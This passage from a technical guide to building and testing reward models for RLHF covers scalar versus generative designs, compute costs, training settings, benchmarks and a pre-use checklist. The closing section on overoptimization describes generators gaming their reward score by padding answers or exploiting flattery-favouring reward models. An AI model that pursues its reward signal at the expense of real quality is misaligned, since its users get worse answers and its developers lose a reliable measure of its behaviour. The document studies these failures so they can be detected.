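| Wu and colleagues, 8B | Average of three benchmarks | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lee and colleagues, 4B | RM-Bench | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, 4B | PPE Correctness | 65.8% | 64.0% |

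Mahan's figures for judging with reasoning come from majority votes over 32 written judgments. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so a single written judgment was probably no better on that benchmark than the one-token verdict.

Lee's team got its best results from a hybrid that writes out its reasoning and then scores each answer with a scalar head. It reached 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness. This suggests that generative models are weaker partly because they express the score as text. The experiments used a single random seed, so small differences may be noise.

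A model choosing between two answers can be right half the time by luck, and training then rewards whatever reasoning it wrote. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. In many models, 20–30% of the correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. When the researchers added a reward for making the same main points as a human critic, accuracy rose by an average of 1.9 points over seven benchmarks. That figure is calculated from the individual scores; the paper's printed average implies a gain of 3.2 points but doesn't match them.

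It is less clear whether reasoning makes a reward model better at training a generator. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested this on fiction in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). A generator wrote two stories for each prompt, a generative reward model picked one, and they trained the generator on these choices with DPO. A larger evaluator, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results. Reward models that reasoned agreed with the evaluator more often on a fixed test set, but those that gave short verdicts produced the better-rated generator in seven of eight comparisons.

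The evaluator gave short verdicts and came from the same model family, which may have biased it toward the short-verdict models. With a different judge, the short-verdict results won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In Lee's experiment, by contrast, the generator trained with the hybrid beat the one trained with a scalar model 58.5% of the time, after adjusting for length, on a mix of chat, mathematics, code and safety prompts. Reasoning probably helps more with problems that have to be worked out, such as calculations, than with judging which story people will enjoy.

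### What it costs to score a million outputs

In tests by Wu and colleagues, their 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds to give a one-token verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one, about 230 times as long. The survey of reward models for reasoning reports a gap of about five times between scalar and generative models in relatively controlled comparisons. The ratio depends heavily on how much the model writes and how many judgments the processor handles at once.

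A rough estimate for a million outputs shows the effect. It assumes that the reward model has 8 billion parameters, that each prompt and its output total 1,000 tokens, and that an Nvidia A100 processor costs $1.70 an hour, roughly the rate used in the earlier computing estimates.

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 16 trillion for each output. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 125 trillion operations a second, so a scalar model would need about 36 hours to score the million outputs.

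A generative model that writes 500 tokens for each of a million outputs does the same initial processing and then writes 500 million tokens. If it handles many judgments at once and writes 2,000 tokens a second in total, the writing adds 69 hours. If it handles one judgment at a time, the processor has to load all 16 gigabytes of the model's weights from memory for every token, which takes about 8 milliseconds per token, or 4 seconds per judgment.

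| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scalar model | 36 | $60 |
| Generative model, many judgments at once | 105 | $180 |
| Generative model, one at a time | 1,150 | $1,950 |

Even the highest figure is well below the $15,000 for one round of the cheapest labels in the earlier budget. Voting raises the cost, to about $3,800 for 32 written judgments per output, even when many are run at once. Delay is often the larger problem, because reinforcement learning has to wait for scores. If the reward model is as large as the generator and writes as much, it roughly doubles the text the system has to produce.

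Developers can save some of this time by having the model reason in writing only on hard cases. Wu's team had its model give a one-token verdict first and continue with its reasoning only if it was uncertain. Average accuracy stayed at about 84%. The time saved ranged from 44% on RewardBench to just under 10% on JudgeBench, a much harder test.

### How large the reward model should be

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even though its largest generator had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes fit the preferences better, but its training was less stable. That instability was also a problem for the value function, a network that helps PPO by predicting the reward an answer will earn, because OpenAI initialized it with the reward model's weights. Using 175-billion-parameter networks for both would also have made reinforcement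 learning require far more compute. In early experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally strong generators.

More recent results show consistent gains from size, at least among small models. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the same 26 million pairs, the average benchmark score rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. Each increase in size added less, but the Llama models improved by 8.7 points between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the shrinking gains aren't a general rule.

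*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits a formula to a different kind of reward model, one that first learns to tell the outputs of different generators apart. Its validation loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}.$$

Ten times as many parameters would therefore reduce the loss by about 9%. The formula describes a smooth improvement in loss, but it doesn't directly predict how much a generator will improve.

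In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter generator reached Elo ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630 with short-verdict reward models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. Across all the short-verdict runs, doubling the reward model's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning 69% of comparisons. Doubling the generator's size was associated with a gain of 176 points.

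These figures come from fiction scored by the same learned evaluator, so the exact gains may not carry over, but they weaken the case for making the reward model smaller than the generator by default. A larger generator costs more every time someone uses it, while a larger reward model adds cost only during training. For a small generator with many users, a reward model several times its size could be worth the extra training cost.

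Generative models may benefit more from size than scalar models do. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged 66–69% and one with 70 billion averaged 72%. The team's generative models scored 63% at 7 billion parameters and 73% at 32 billion. But the smaller generative model started from a base that scored only 52% before training, and the scalar models had different training data.

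### How much the choice matters with the same data

Better data can outweigh all of these choices. In 2024, Skywork released a scalar reward model that started from Llama 3.1 8B and averaged 69.1 on the seven benchmarks. Its successor used the same starting model and basic design but was trained on the 26 million curated pairs, and it averaged 85.8. Even the new 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 75.2, beat the previous 70-billion-parameter leader, at 73.8. Liu and colleagues also looked at variants of an earlier 27-billion-parameter model that were trained with modified losses, and none beat the original on average.

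When trained on the same data, the scalar, pairwise and best generative models in Mahan's main experiment scored within about a point of each other on familiar prompts. The design mattered far more on unfamiliar prompts. After training on pairs about mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, even though it had predicted about 94% of held-out preferences from its own dataset. The generative model that wrote out its reasoning got 87.2% of the RewardBench questions right.

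Written reasoning may also reduce the number of labels a developer needs. Wu's reasoning model averaged 84.2% on three benchmarks after training on 20,000 examples. Liu's scalar model, which also started from Qwen3 8B, averaged 83.2% on the same benchmarks after training on 26 million pairs. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench and JudgeBench, while the reasoning model scored higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model recognizes correct answers despite differences in style. A developer with plenty of good labels for the prompts its users send can therefore start with a scalar model. A developer with few labels, or with users who ask about unfamiliar subjects, has more reason to pay for written judgments.

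## Tuning the reward model and testing it before use

Training a reward model is quick by the standards of language models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, one pass over 10,000 pairs took about two GPU-hours. A developer can therefore train many versions. Choosing between them is harder, because the usual measure, accuracy on held-out pairs, poorly predicts how good a generator trained with the reward model will be.

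### The starting checkpoint

A reward model inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the language model it starts from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models while building the benchmark *RewardBench 2*. With the same preference data, a reward model that started from plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 out of 100, while one that started from Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the two figures were 68.2 and 73.3. In mathematics, where Qwen is strong, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model beat one that started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A poor choice of starting model therefore tends to show up as low accuracy in one subject, which more preference pairs may not fix.

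Another reason Meta started its *Llama 2* reward models from chat checkpoints was to give them the same knowledge as the generator. If the generator has learned facts that the reward model hasn't, the reward model can't separate true statements from invented ones and may favor the inventions. But a fine-tuned checkpoint isn't always better than the plain pretrained model, and trying both adds little expense. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which used Google's PaLM 2 models, a reward model for summaries predicted human choices less accurately when it started from the fine-tuned generator than from the pretrained model.

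### Learning rate and number of passes

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Most published values are close to $10^{-5}$, with lower rates for larger networks. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven values and chose $1.5\times10^{-5}$ for 1.3 billion parameters and $5\times10^{-6}$ for 6.7 billion. Meta used $5\times10^{-6}$ for its 70-billion-parameter model and $10^{-5}$ for the rest. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, needs a higher rate. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used $10^{-4}$ with LoRA and $10^{-5}$ without it.

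The best rate also depends on the number of epochs, or full passes through the training data. The table gives average RewardBench 2 scores from one of Malik and colleagues' sweeps, which used a single starting model and dataset.

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

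At the lowest learning rate, one epoch was too little training. The usual signs are a training loss that is still falling when training ends and low accuracy on both training and held-out pairs. At the highest rate, every extra epoch made the model worse. When this happens, the training loss may jump around, or it may fall while results on held-out pairs deteriorate.

Most projects stop training after one epoch. Meta did so for Llama 2 because longer training had led to overfitting, and *HelpSteer3* (2025) gives the same reason. Preference labels are noisy, and a network that sees a wrong label several times can memorize it. The Bradley–Terry loss makes this worse because it keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even after the network has memorized the pairs.

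Suppose that five labels in six are right, as in the earlier model of rater agreement. The average loss on new labels is then lowest, at 0.45, when the better answer scores $\log 5$, or about 1.6, higher than the worse one. If further training stretches this gap to 5, the loss on new labels rises to 0.84. Accuracy doesn't change, because the better answer still has the higher score. A developer who watches only held-out accuracy will miss this kind of overfitting, which shows up in held-out loss.

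That may be why some researchers report no harm from longer training. In *A Long Way to Go*, accuracy on held-out pairs barely fell even after five epochs, though the models the researchers used were trained for one or two. The reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) were also trained for five epochs and reached 60–75% accuracy on validation data. Malik's team lists the 18 best models for different combinations of starting model and data, and eight of them were trained for two epochs. One epoch is a sensible default, with a second if the held-out loss is still falling.

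### Pairs from the same prompt

While developing InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs from a ranking can cause overfitting within a single epoch, because each of nine ranked answers appears in eight pairs. The held-out loss may then start to rise before the first epoch ends. To avoid this, they kept each prompt's pairs together. They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, because otherwise a prompt with nine ranked answers would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four.

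Meta later put each prompt and all its answers in one long sequence, with the answers in random order. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

All pairs from the same prompt also have to go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the test accuracy will be too high, and the training curves won't show the error.

### Margins and soft labels

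When raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, developers can add a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

In an example from Lambert, raters give one answer 5 points and the other 2, so the margin is 3. If the reward model already scores the better answer 3 points higher, it gives that answer a 95% chance of being preferred, and training on the pair without a margin changes the model little. Subtracting the margin from the score difference lowers the probability used in the loss to 50% and makes the gradient about ten times as large.

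Margins seem to help only modestly. They made Llama 2's helpfulness model more accurate, mainly on pairs whose answers clearly differed, but Meta dropped them for Llama 3 because the gains shrank as the dataset grew. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that margins helped when applied to all the data but made little difference when applied only to strong preferences. Combining margins with soft labels worked well for those pairs. Soft labels set the target probability below 1 (at 0.9, for example), which stops the network from fitting the pairs too quickly.

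A margin that is too large would spread the scores out and let the easy pairs dominate training. Accuracy would probably drop on pairs that raters marked "slightly better". Margins also change how score gaps translate into probabilities, so a gap of 1 no longer means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response.

### Putting the scores on a scale

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, but their spread matters because the KL penalty doesn't scale with the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If the scores are too spread out, perhaps because the reward model was trained for too many epochs, the penalty is relatively weaker at the same $\beta$, and the generator moves away from the reference model much faster than in earlier runs. If the scores are too close together, the generator hardly moves.

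For Llama 2, Meta "whitened" the scores, shifting and rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Meta found this important for stable training and for balancing the scores against the KL penalty.

### Correcting for length

Reward models can be more biased toward length than people are. Stiennon's team asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. Its larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people chose it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

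The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty for each word, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. A developer could subtract the average rise in score per word, but this would remove too much, because some long answers are better because they contain more. The reward model would then score complete answers below curt ones, and the generator would learn to leave things out.

Another approach gives the reward model the answer's length as a separate input. Oprea and Bâra (2026) did this in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, along with measures of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. They tested ten language models on Anthropic's public comparisons, and the ROC-AUC score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But ROC-AUC here measures how well the models predict the raters' choices, including any made because an answer was long, so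 the higher score isn't evidence that the length bias went away.

Changing the training pairs seems more promising. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, left the preferred answer unchanged and rewrote the rejected one to include a superficial feature that the reward model tended to score highly. Further training on such pairs made reward models harder to exploit and largely preserved their general accuracy. To correct for length, developers would pad the rejected answers with repetition, so that the reward model could learn that padding doesn't improve an answer without learning that detail is bad.

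### How much depends on the random seed

Two training runs with identical data and settings give different reward models, because the scalar head starts with random weights and the pairs are shuffled. Stiennon's team found that both affected the results, so it trained with three to ten random seeds and kept the model that did best on validation data.

Reward models trained with different random seeds can be similarly accurate and still score outputs very differently. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes 25 reward models that did about equally well on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. Most developers download a single pretrained model and can only vary the later training, so comparing their own seeds will probably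 understate how arbitrary the scores are.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scalar heads, each with about 2,000 weights, on top of one shared network. Even with so little difference between the models, their scores for the same answers differed by more than a constant shift.

The seed that scores highest out of ten may have done so by chance, since the standard error is about 1.4 points with 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 70%. Its accuracy should be measured on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

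### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

An accuracy of 72% sounds poor until one compares it with the raters. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which in the simple model of agreement means that each label is right with probability $p$ of about 0.84. Even a perfect reward model would then match only 84% of the labels. If a reward model's measured accuracy is $a$, the share of pairs it ranks correctly is

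$$q = \frac{a + p - 1}{2p - 1}.$$

Ouyang's reward models had an accuracy of 72.4%, which gives a $q$ of about 83%, so they were roughly as reliable as a single labeler. An accuracy well above 84% would suggest that test prompts had leaked into the training data. Labeling each test pair by the majority vote of three raters would raise the ceiling to about 93%, though by less where the raters' tastes really differ.

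The average also depends on how many of the test pairs are close calls. Meta reported accuracy separately for each strength of preference, with each Llama 2 reward model tested on its own kind of data:

| How raters described the better answer | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
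| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The two averages are nearly the same, but the helpfulness model was wrong on almost a fifth of the clearest pairs and the safety model on about one in 18. Mistakes on clear pairs are more worrying than near-random scores on pairs that the raters couldn't tell apart. As a generator improves, more of its response pairs will also be close in quality, so accuracy on new pairs can fall even if the reward model is no worse. Comparing versions of a reward model therefore requires a fixed test set.

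Targeted edits can reveal errors that an average hides. Stiennon et al. swapped the roles of the people in their reference summaries, and the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. He et al. used edits to check explanations of a reward model's scores. An explanation passed only if adding the named feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35–38% of the time, and the best specially trained model's passed 48% of the time. So a plausible guess about what a reward model responds to is more likely to be wrong than right, and a developer should test it by editing answers and scoring them again.

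### RewardBench and its successor

Public benchmarks let people compare reward models from different developers. The first widely used one was *RewardBench* (2024), which has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. Some pairs contrast working code with buggy code, and others contrast a proper refusal with a harmful reply.

RewardBench soon became less useful for choosing between the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Malik's team suspects that some developers had tuned their models to the benchmark, because scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own.

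RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The overall score averages six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

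The ties area covers questions with many correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the correct answers. A model that scored "red" far above "green" would push a generator to say "red" every time.

Quality checks differed by area. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on which answer was right, which removed around 30% of the questions. The team checked every mathematics question by hand.

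The highest score in the paper is 84.1, from the Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model trained on 26 million curated pairs. Its weakest area was precise instructions, at 66.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chatbot acting as a judge, averaged 79.5 but led in mathematics with 89.8. Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Both chatbots date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

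### What the benchmark predicts

Malik and colleagues also checked whether a high RewardBench 2 score leads to better outputs. They had a generator write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests and used each of 113 reward models to choose one. The accuracy of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

For reinforcement learning, the link was much weaker. The team used PPO to train the same generator with each of 17 reward models. The generator was Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. Its last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

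| Starting model and preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, high learning rate, 3 epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, Tulu data with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score did predict failure, but above about 50, all the reward models that matched the generator gave nearly the same result. The overtrained reward model in the second row scored 18 points lower on the benchmark than the one in the first, yet the generators trained with them differed by only 0.2 points.

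The best reward model in the table barely improved the generator. It started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, whereas the generator came from Tulu, and sharing a base model wasn't enough to make up for that difference. The drop for the model trained only on Skywork data suggests that training prompts mattered too. Weakening the KL penalty for the mismatched models did not close the gap.

It isn't clear why the mismatch does so much harm. Malik's team found that reward models slightly favor outputs from the language model they started from, but that effect looks too small to explain the whole gap. The experiments also used only one generator. Still, it is reasonable to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from your own generator's family, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

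### Whether reward models follow different preferences

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer. Users also want different styles, and a good answer for a lawyer may be a bad one for a teenager. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its ranking of answers when the request in the prompt changes.

Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers to the same basic request, written in styles that differ clearly in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a new prompt for each answer, so that this answer was the best fit of the four. In an item on armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition matches a short, formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop matches a long, casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, for a total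 of 12 prompts per item.

The benchmark has three measures:

- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of comparisons in which the matching answer scores higher than one of the other three. Guessing gives 50%.
- **Best-of-N accuracy** is the share of cases in which the matching answer scores higher than all three others. Guessing gives 25%.
- **Ranking consistency** is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produce exactly the same order of the four answers.

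The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had a pairwise accuracy of 69.97%, the highest of the 24 models and setups tested. Its best-of-N accuracy was 49.16%. If its errors were independent and evenly spread, it would get three comparisons in a row right only 34% of the time, so the errors must cluster on certain prompts. Its ranking consistency was 57.95%, so rewording a prompt changed the order of the answers about 42% of the time.

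Qwen3-235B, a much larger chatbot, did about as well on the first two measures when it ranked all four answers at once (69.77% and 49.27%). But its consistency was only 16.34%, so its larger size didn't make its rankings stable.

These are poor results, given that each prompt was written to make one answer the best fit, so the reward models didn't have to guess anyone's private taste. But language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the items, so some of the matches labeled correct may be debatable. Zhou and Li also didn't test whether a better RMGAP score leads to a better generator.

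### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Suppose a generator produces four answers to a prompt equally often. A is the best, followed by B, C and D. Two reward models score them as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 6 of 6 |
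| Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |

In the simplest kind of generator, which has one adjustable number for each answer, the gradient for A is

$$\pi(A)\,\big(r(A) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(A)$ is A's current probability and $\bar r$ is the average score. Model 1 gives $0.25 \times 0.015$, or about 0.004. Model 2 gives $0.25 \times 0.45$, or about 0.11, which is 30 times as much. Model 2 confuses B and C, but the generator learns to produce A far sooner.

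Multiplying Model 1's scores by 30 would solve the problem here, but rescaling won't work if the reward model uses most of its range on outputs the generator almost never produces. For example, a model might give gibberish −10 and every sensible answer about 0.5. It could do well on a benchmark with obviously bad answers, but rescaling its scores to a standard range would still leave those of the sensible answers close together.

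Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this formally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Let $V$ be the variance of the scores over the generator's own outputs for a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved that, for a generator of the simple kind above, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast if it scores a single good answer far above everything else.

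Their experiments used a generator with 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth that ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. All the scores were on the same overall scale. The sixth model was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the generator much more slowly than models that ranked only 59–66% of the generator's own outputs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores.

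After one epoch, the variance correlated with the generator's improvement at 0.83. Accuracy on the generator's outputs correlated with it at −0.28, and an average of accuracy and variance at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them artificial, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer training, the imperfect models stopped helping sooner and could make the generator worse.

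High variance isn't enough either. In another test with public reward models, the one with the most widely spread scores produced the largest gains in its own score, but the generators improved less as measured by ArmoRM because that reward model had low accuracy. The best reward model also differed between generators, because variance depends on what the generator writes.

Unlike PPO, best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results much better than PPO results.

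### A checklist before use

Most of these tests take minutes or hours. RewardBench 2, for example, takes about eight minutes for a typical model with 8 billion parameters. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

| Test | What to look for | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare training and test prompts | No prompt, or close copy of one, appears in both | A split by pair instead of by prompt |
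| Plot the held-out loss | It is flat or still falling at the end | Too many epochs, or too high a learning rate |
| Measure accuracy by strength of preference | About as accurate overall as a single rater, and 80–90% or more on clear pairs | Noisy labels, or a weak starting checkpoint |
| Train at least three seeds | They rank the generator's outputs in much the same order | Too little data of the kind the generator produces |
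| Pad answers with filler, or add headings | Scores don't rise | Raters' biases in the training pairs |
| Insert a factual error | Scores fall | A starting model that lacks the knowledge |
| Run RewardBench 2 | No very low score in an area that users need | Missing data or a weak checkpoint for that area |
| Reword prompts, then change the style they ask for | Rewording leaves the order alone, and a new style changes it | Scores that depend too little on the prompt |
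| Score 16 outputs per prompt from the current generator | Scores differ more between outputs than between seeds | Training pairs unlike the generator's outputs |
| Show people the top-scoring output and a random one | They clearly prefer the top-scoring one | Good benchmark results that don't carry over |
| Do a short reinforcement learning run | People prefer the new outputs, not just the reward model | A reward model that doesn't match the generator |

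## What goes wrong when a generator is trained against the score

Even a carefully tested reward model makes some errors, and training a generator against it tends to find them. Suppose a score equals an output's true quality plus a random error. An output can then score highly because it is good or because the error happens to be in its favor, and training makes both kinds more likely. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_q$ and $V_e$, then

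$$\text{expected gain in quality} = \frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e}\times\text{gain in score}.$$

If the error has half the variance of quality, a 3-point rise in score brings a 2-point rise in quality. The shortfall is disappointing but fairly harmless, because quality still rises with the score.

Training changes what the generator writes, but the reward model learned patterns that held among the outputs raters compared, which came from an earlier generator. If the longer answers in that data were usually better, the reward model may score length highly. The generator can then keep raising its score by writing answers longer than any the raters saw, even past the point where length helps. *Helping or Herding?* reports that reward models trained on the same data differed more in how they ranked a generator's summaries as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

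Past some point, a higher score no longer means a better output. Researchers call this overoptimization.

### The gold reward model experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They labeled 100,000 pairs with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a generator against each proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model. In most runs they turned off the KL penalty.

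The proxy's score climbed, while the gold score rose and then fell. The team measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point as

$$d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi$ is the optimized generator and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the generator before optimization. Two formulas fit the gold score $R$, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

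$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$R$ is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is 0 for the starting generator. $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces the gains. Both differ between the two methods and can depend on the reward model's size and training data. The logarithm is natural.

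For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for the best of 16. Gao's team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N=1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$.

To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the slope of $R_{\text{RL}}$ to zero:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0,\qquad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta d^*.$$

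With illustrative values of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at about 0.90 when $d^*=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, which is a KL divergence of about 20.

In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. The last column of the table shows the example with $\beta$ lowered to 0.15 by a larger reward model.

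| KL divergence from the start | Gold score, $\beta=0.2$ | Gold score, $\beta=0.15$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| 150 | −0.01 | 1.52 |

By a KL divergence of 150, a generator trained against the smaller reward model has lost all of its improvement, while one trained against the larger model is only just past its peak quality.

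More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the generator's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which it peaked.

The experiment leaves out errors in human raters' judgment, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If raters prefer flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will give it higher scores, which the curves will show as higher quality. Real overoptimization could therefore start earlier than the curves show.

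### What newer work has changed

Later studies have found the same rise and fall with other models and methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to direct preference methods such as DPO.

Gao's team had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the generator is allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

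$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

In this reasoning, optimization means picking the best of many outputs whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of $n$ such outputs is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ outputs. Once the distance the generator has moved, $K$, reaches about $\log M$, the labels contain no more information for it to use, and moving further only risks overoptimization.

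The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Increasing $M$ from 30,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 11%.

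These tests used best-of-N and reweighted sampled outputs, without training a generator. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a developer using PPO can't take a KL limit directly from this rule.

### What the failures look like

Padding is the easiest failure to measure. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF doubled the average length of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When the reward took length into account, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra text was evidently unnecessary.

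The reward model may not have caused all of this growth. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, cites evidence that GRPO can itself lengthen answers, especially wrong ones, even when the reward comes from automatic checks.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers both at their original length of about 170 words and padded to about 480. An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, were more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct one when the correct one was padded. Training against these newer models could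 make a generator too terse.

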